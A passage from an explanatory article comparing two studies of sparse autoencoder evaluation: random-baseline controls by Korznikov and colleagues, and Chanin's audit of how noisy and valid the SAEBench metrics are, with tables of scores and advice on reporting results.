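| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
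| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the automated interpretation test, GPT-4o mini judged 200 latents from each SAE on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their main comparison picks the best baseline separately for each metric. It uses the soft-frozen decoder for reconstruction, descriptions and RAVEL, and the frozen decoder for probing. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every metric. The completely frozen ones are far behind on explained variance and clearly behind on RAVEL.

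### How random the best baseline is

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. If *r* is a latent's random starting direction, training can move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *u* is any unit vector perpendicular to *r*. The random part accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the squared length, which leaves 36% free to learn. In 2,304 dimensions, *r* is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can set *u* almost equal to that feature and give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. By chance, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

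Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than 10<sup>−315</sup> of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any starting direction. This rules out a close match, but the 36% of squared length left free still allows a partial one. They also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, less than 10% of the squared length is free, yet a latent can still reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature. Explained variance was 0.691 and the RAVEL score was 0.681. Both fell, to 0.430 and 0.562, when the same kind of starting directions could not change at all, so a small amount of learning evidently makes a large difference. (The frozen decoder in the table did better on reconstruction because its random directions followed the covariance of real activations.)

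The same geometry complicates their explanation for the baselines' success, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 or 0.9 to its starting point may already contain a good deal of a feature. They suggest that SAEs reconstruct well through tiny adjustments to random directions and never need to discover features. Their evidence is that after 5% of training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points.

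Part of the criticism still holds, because good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE's directions are accurate. Even from the most favourable starting point, a soft-frozen latent, whose direction is held near a random one, can reach a similarity of only about 0.67 with a typical feature. Researchers often require 0.8 to count a feature as recovered. Yet a dictionary of such latents explained 79% of the variance, had descriptions that scored 0.88, and matched the trained SAE on RAVEL. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE also explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, so changing the activation function can affect reconstruction as much as soft-freezing does.

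The results from other models add little evidence that the baselines can match a trained SAE, because all the RAVEL scores were close to 0.5, which indicates no separation. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama 3 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.533 and 0.48 to 0.52.

Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the remaining cases.

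### Why wide dictionaries pass probing tests by chance

The frozen encoder's latents respond to random directions, yet the best latent for each label had an average accuracy of 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept.

A simplified calculation shows how the best of many random directions can predict a label better than a typical one. Suppose a label shifts the activation by six standard deviations along one direction, so that a probe along that direction is right 99.9% of the time, and the activation otherwise varies equally in all 2,304 dimensions. A typical random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the label's direction. The shift along this random direction is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a probe is right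 52% of the time. The best of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of about 0.09, which raises the accuracy to 61%. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer dimensions, which makes good matches more likely. With 100 dimensions, the best similarity would be about 0.42 and the accuracy about 90%.

Testing on held-out examples does not remove this effect. The chosen direction is in the dictionary by chance, but it does overlap with the label's direction, so the probe also works on new text. The right baseline for a wide SAE's probing score is therefore the score of a random encoder of the same width, not 50%.

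### Scoring the same SAE twice

These controls test whether a metric can distinguish learning from no learning. Researchers more often use metrics to choose between two trained SAEs, which requires scores precise enough to reveal small differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published by David Chanin in May 2026, examines how well SAEBench's tests do this. It covers the original tests and sae-probes, a later addition to the suite. sae-probes replaces the five sparse probing datasets with the 113 collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, and uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularise each probe.

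Chanin began by scoring one Gemma Scope SAE, with about 65,000 latents, five times on each test. Only the random seed changed, so any variation in the scores was noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least

$$\Delta^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier when *s* comes from only five measurements. These are some of the thresholds:

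| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
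| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.345 | 0.039 |

TPP usually ablates 10 latents. At that setting, the average score is 0.025 and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04, so an SAE would have to score more than twice the average for the difference to be reliable. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores are both noisy, but their average is very stable, so when one rises between runs, the other falls by nearly the same amount.

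Averaging three scores for each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3*s*, by the same formula. The thresholds in the table are only a guide, because the noise differed by up to a factor of two across the four SAEs that Chanin tested. The thresholds also leave out variation from retraining an SAE, which can be larger than the scoring noise.

### Scores during training

If training improves an SAE, a good metric should generally rise as training goes on. Chanin trained four SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and saved 28 snapshots of each. There was one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 50, and one of each at 100. Reconstruction, both versions of probing, automated interpretability and the RAVEL average all improved with training.

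SCR and TPP often got worse during training. With 50 or more latents ablated, both scores fell for all four SAEs. At SCR's usual setting of 10 latents, the score fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger slope amounts to a fall of about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens after warm-up. For comparison, finished SAEs for the same layer typically score between 0.17 and 0.29.

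A score that falls during training could still come from a valid metric. Absorption lowers the training loss, so an SAE could become worse at separating concepts as it trains. The other metrics show no sign of this, but settling the question requires data with known features.

The snapshots also show how well each metric separates the four SAEs. Chanin divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation of one SAE's scores around its trend. This signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing, 2.6 for the RAVEL average and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Choosing the better SAE from a single snapshot is little better than chance when the ratio is near 1.

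Squared error is so steady because it averages over a very large number of activations and needs no labelled data, trained probe, sample of latents or language model as judge. Training also minimises it directly, so it changes smoothly. It also had an advantage in this comparison, because two of the SAEs could use twice as many latents as the others, which lowers error whether or not the features are right.

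That advantage disappeared in a harder comparison. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs that all had an L0 of 100 and differed only in how many smaller nested groups each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant three times, so the variation in every score could be divided into differences between variants, differences between runs of the same variant, and fluctuation between snapshots. Differences between variants accounted for 39% of the variation in squared error, 25% in sae-probes at *k* = 5, and 9% in SCR with 10 latents. They accounted for only 5% in sparse probing at *k* = 1, while differences between runs accounted for 71%.

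Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction or the share of latents still in use, and the other three were sae-probes at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 and the RAVEL average. On nine scores, a different variant won in each of the three runs, which is no more than random scores would produce. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for the similar Matryoshka variants. The suite gives the least guidance on small design changes, which are what researchers usually compare.

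### Comparing scores with the truth

To see which metrics follow the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of L0, and rebuilt three of the tests with synthetic features as labels. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. The combinations stand for concepts such as "the letter L", which a language model might represent as separate features for the capital and the small letter. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and the SAEs' MCC with the true features:

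| Test | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, *k* = 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, single features, *k* = 16 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, *k* = 1 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, *k* = 16 | 0.87 |
| TPP, 10 latents ablated | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.65 |
| SCR, 100 latents ablated | −0.15 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | −0.64 |

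Sparse probing did best overall, but its scores saturate, so near the top of the scale they don't distinguish a moderately good dictionary from a much better one. At *k* = 16, almost every trained SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing accuracy also tracked MCC more closely than it tracked the F1 of the latents' firing. Each probe learns its own threshold, so weak firings when the feature is absent barely lower its accuracy, even if they are frequent.

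SCR looks acceptable at its usual setting, with a correlation of 0.65. But Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, with 4,096 true directions and exactly the right activations, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because it has only one latent for the unwanted feature. When SCR ablates ten latents, the other nine must represent something else, and the classifier may need some of them. A worse dictionary spreads the unwanted feature over several latents, so ablating ten would do less harm. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when SCR ablates hundreds.

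TPP's score at its usual setting was unrelated to MCC when the labels were features the SAE had room to learn. Oddly, the correlation rose to 0.42 when the labels were rarer features that the SAE was not expected to represent.

Chanin also changed the synthetic data, for example by making features fire more often. Across these datasets, SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This is weak evidence against SCR in particular, because each new dataset had only five trained SAEs and the correlation for single-feature probing varied just as much, from 0.00 to 1.00. The perfect dictionary's low ranking and the falling scores during training are better reasons to distrust SCR. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

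That advice affects the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which led the SAEBench results partly because of their SCR and TPP scores. The evidence for them now comes more from RAVEL, probing and the absorption test. The audit did not cover the absorption test, and it could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against ground truth, because RAVEL needs a real language model to edit and automated interpretability needs real text.

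### Repeatable scores and valid scores

A repeatable metric gives nearly the same score each time, while a valid one gives higher scores to SAEs that are better in the respect it is supposed to measure. For example, the number of latents in an SAE is perfectly repeatable but doesn't measure quality.

Squared error is the most repeatable of the scores, but earlier sections gave several cases in which a wrong dictionary had a lower error than the right one. Repeatable scores can also disagree about which dictionary is best. Among the Matryoshka variants, the one with one smaller group had the lowest squared error in all three training runs, and the one with four had the highest. This is expected, because each additional group adds an objective that competes with reconstruction by the full dictionary. But the variant with two groups scored best on sae-probes at *k* = 5 in all three runs.

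Probing has a blind spot that no amount of repetition would reveal. Chanin took a trained Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent wrote a direction belonging to another. He also replaced the SAE with one that had random weights and the same L0. To save computing time, these comparisons used a reduced set of tasks:

| | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
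| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling an SAE's decoder makes its reconstructions useless but leaves its probing and description scores unchanged, because both scores depend only on when latents fire. They can be valid measures of the encoder, but they give no direct information about the dictionary. RAVEL and SCR edit the activation through the decoder, so shuffling the decoder destroys their scores. SCR therefore passes this test, though it fails others.

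### Two verdicts on probing

Korznikov and colleagues argue that probing scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, while Chanin finds that sae-probes is the most reliable test in the audit. The shuffled decoder resolves much of this apparent conflict. Probing uses only the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen at random directions. The frozen decoder's good probing score is therefore weak evidence against the metric, and the frozen encoder is the fairer control.

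On that control, the two studies found nearly the same results. At *k* = 5, Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.849 for the trained SAE and 0.731 for the frozen encoder, a difference of 0.118. Chanin measured 0.858 and 0.744, a difference of 0.114. One study describes the random encoder as competitive, and the other says that probing detects it. Both descriptions are fair, because the gap is much larger than the noise and the random score is far above 0.5.

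Much of the remaining difference comes from the number of datasets and the choice of *k*. Korznikov and colleagues probed on SAEBench's original five datasets, and their headline figures use a single latent (*k* = 1). For the fully trained SAE in the table, those scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 across training runs, so gaps of a few hundredths are hard to detect. Sae-probes averages over 113 datasets and is much less noisy.

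The studies also test different properties of the metric. A test can rank trained SAEs in roughly the right order even if a random one scores fairly well, but the random SAE's score is then the right baseline. On sae-probes, the trained SAE's 0.881 covers about half of the distance from the random encoder's 0.745 to 1, although it looks close to perfect when compared with guessing.

### Reporting results

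A random baseline is informative only if it randomises the part of the SAE that the metric uses. Probing and feature descriptions use the encoder, while RAVEL and other editing tests use the decoder. Claims about what a language model has learned also need a comparison with an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data and with the same settings as any new SAE design, then reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail.

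Scoring an SAE several times with different seeds measures the noise in the test. Checking whether a difference between SAEs comes from their design also requires training each design with several seeds. Using many datasets reduces the chance that a few unusual labels determine the result. Chanin suggests reporting reconstruction, both kinds of probing, the RAVEL average and automated interpretability by default. Description scores should also come from the same procedure for every SAE in the comparison.

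Comparing a new SAE design with baselines takes a moderate amount of compute for small models. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU, so training a new design and three baselines three times each would take about 144 GPU-hours. Very large SAEs would need far more. But shuffling a trained decoder or substituting a random encoder requires no further training, so even a group with only enough compute for one training run can report those two controls.
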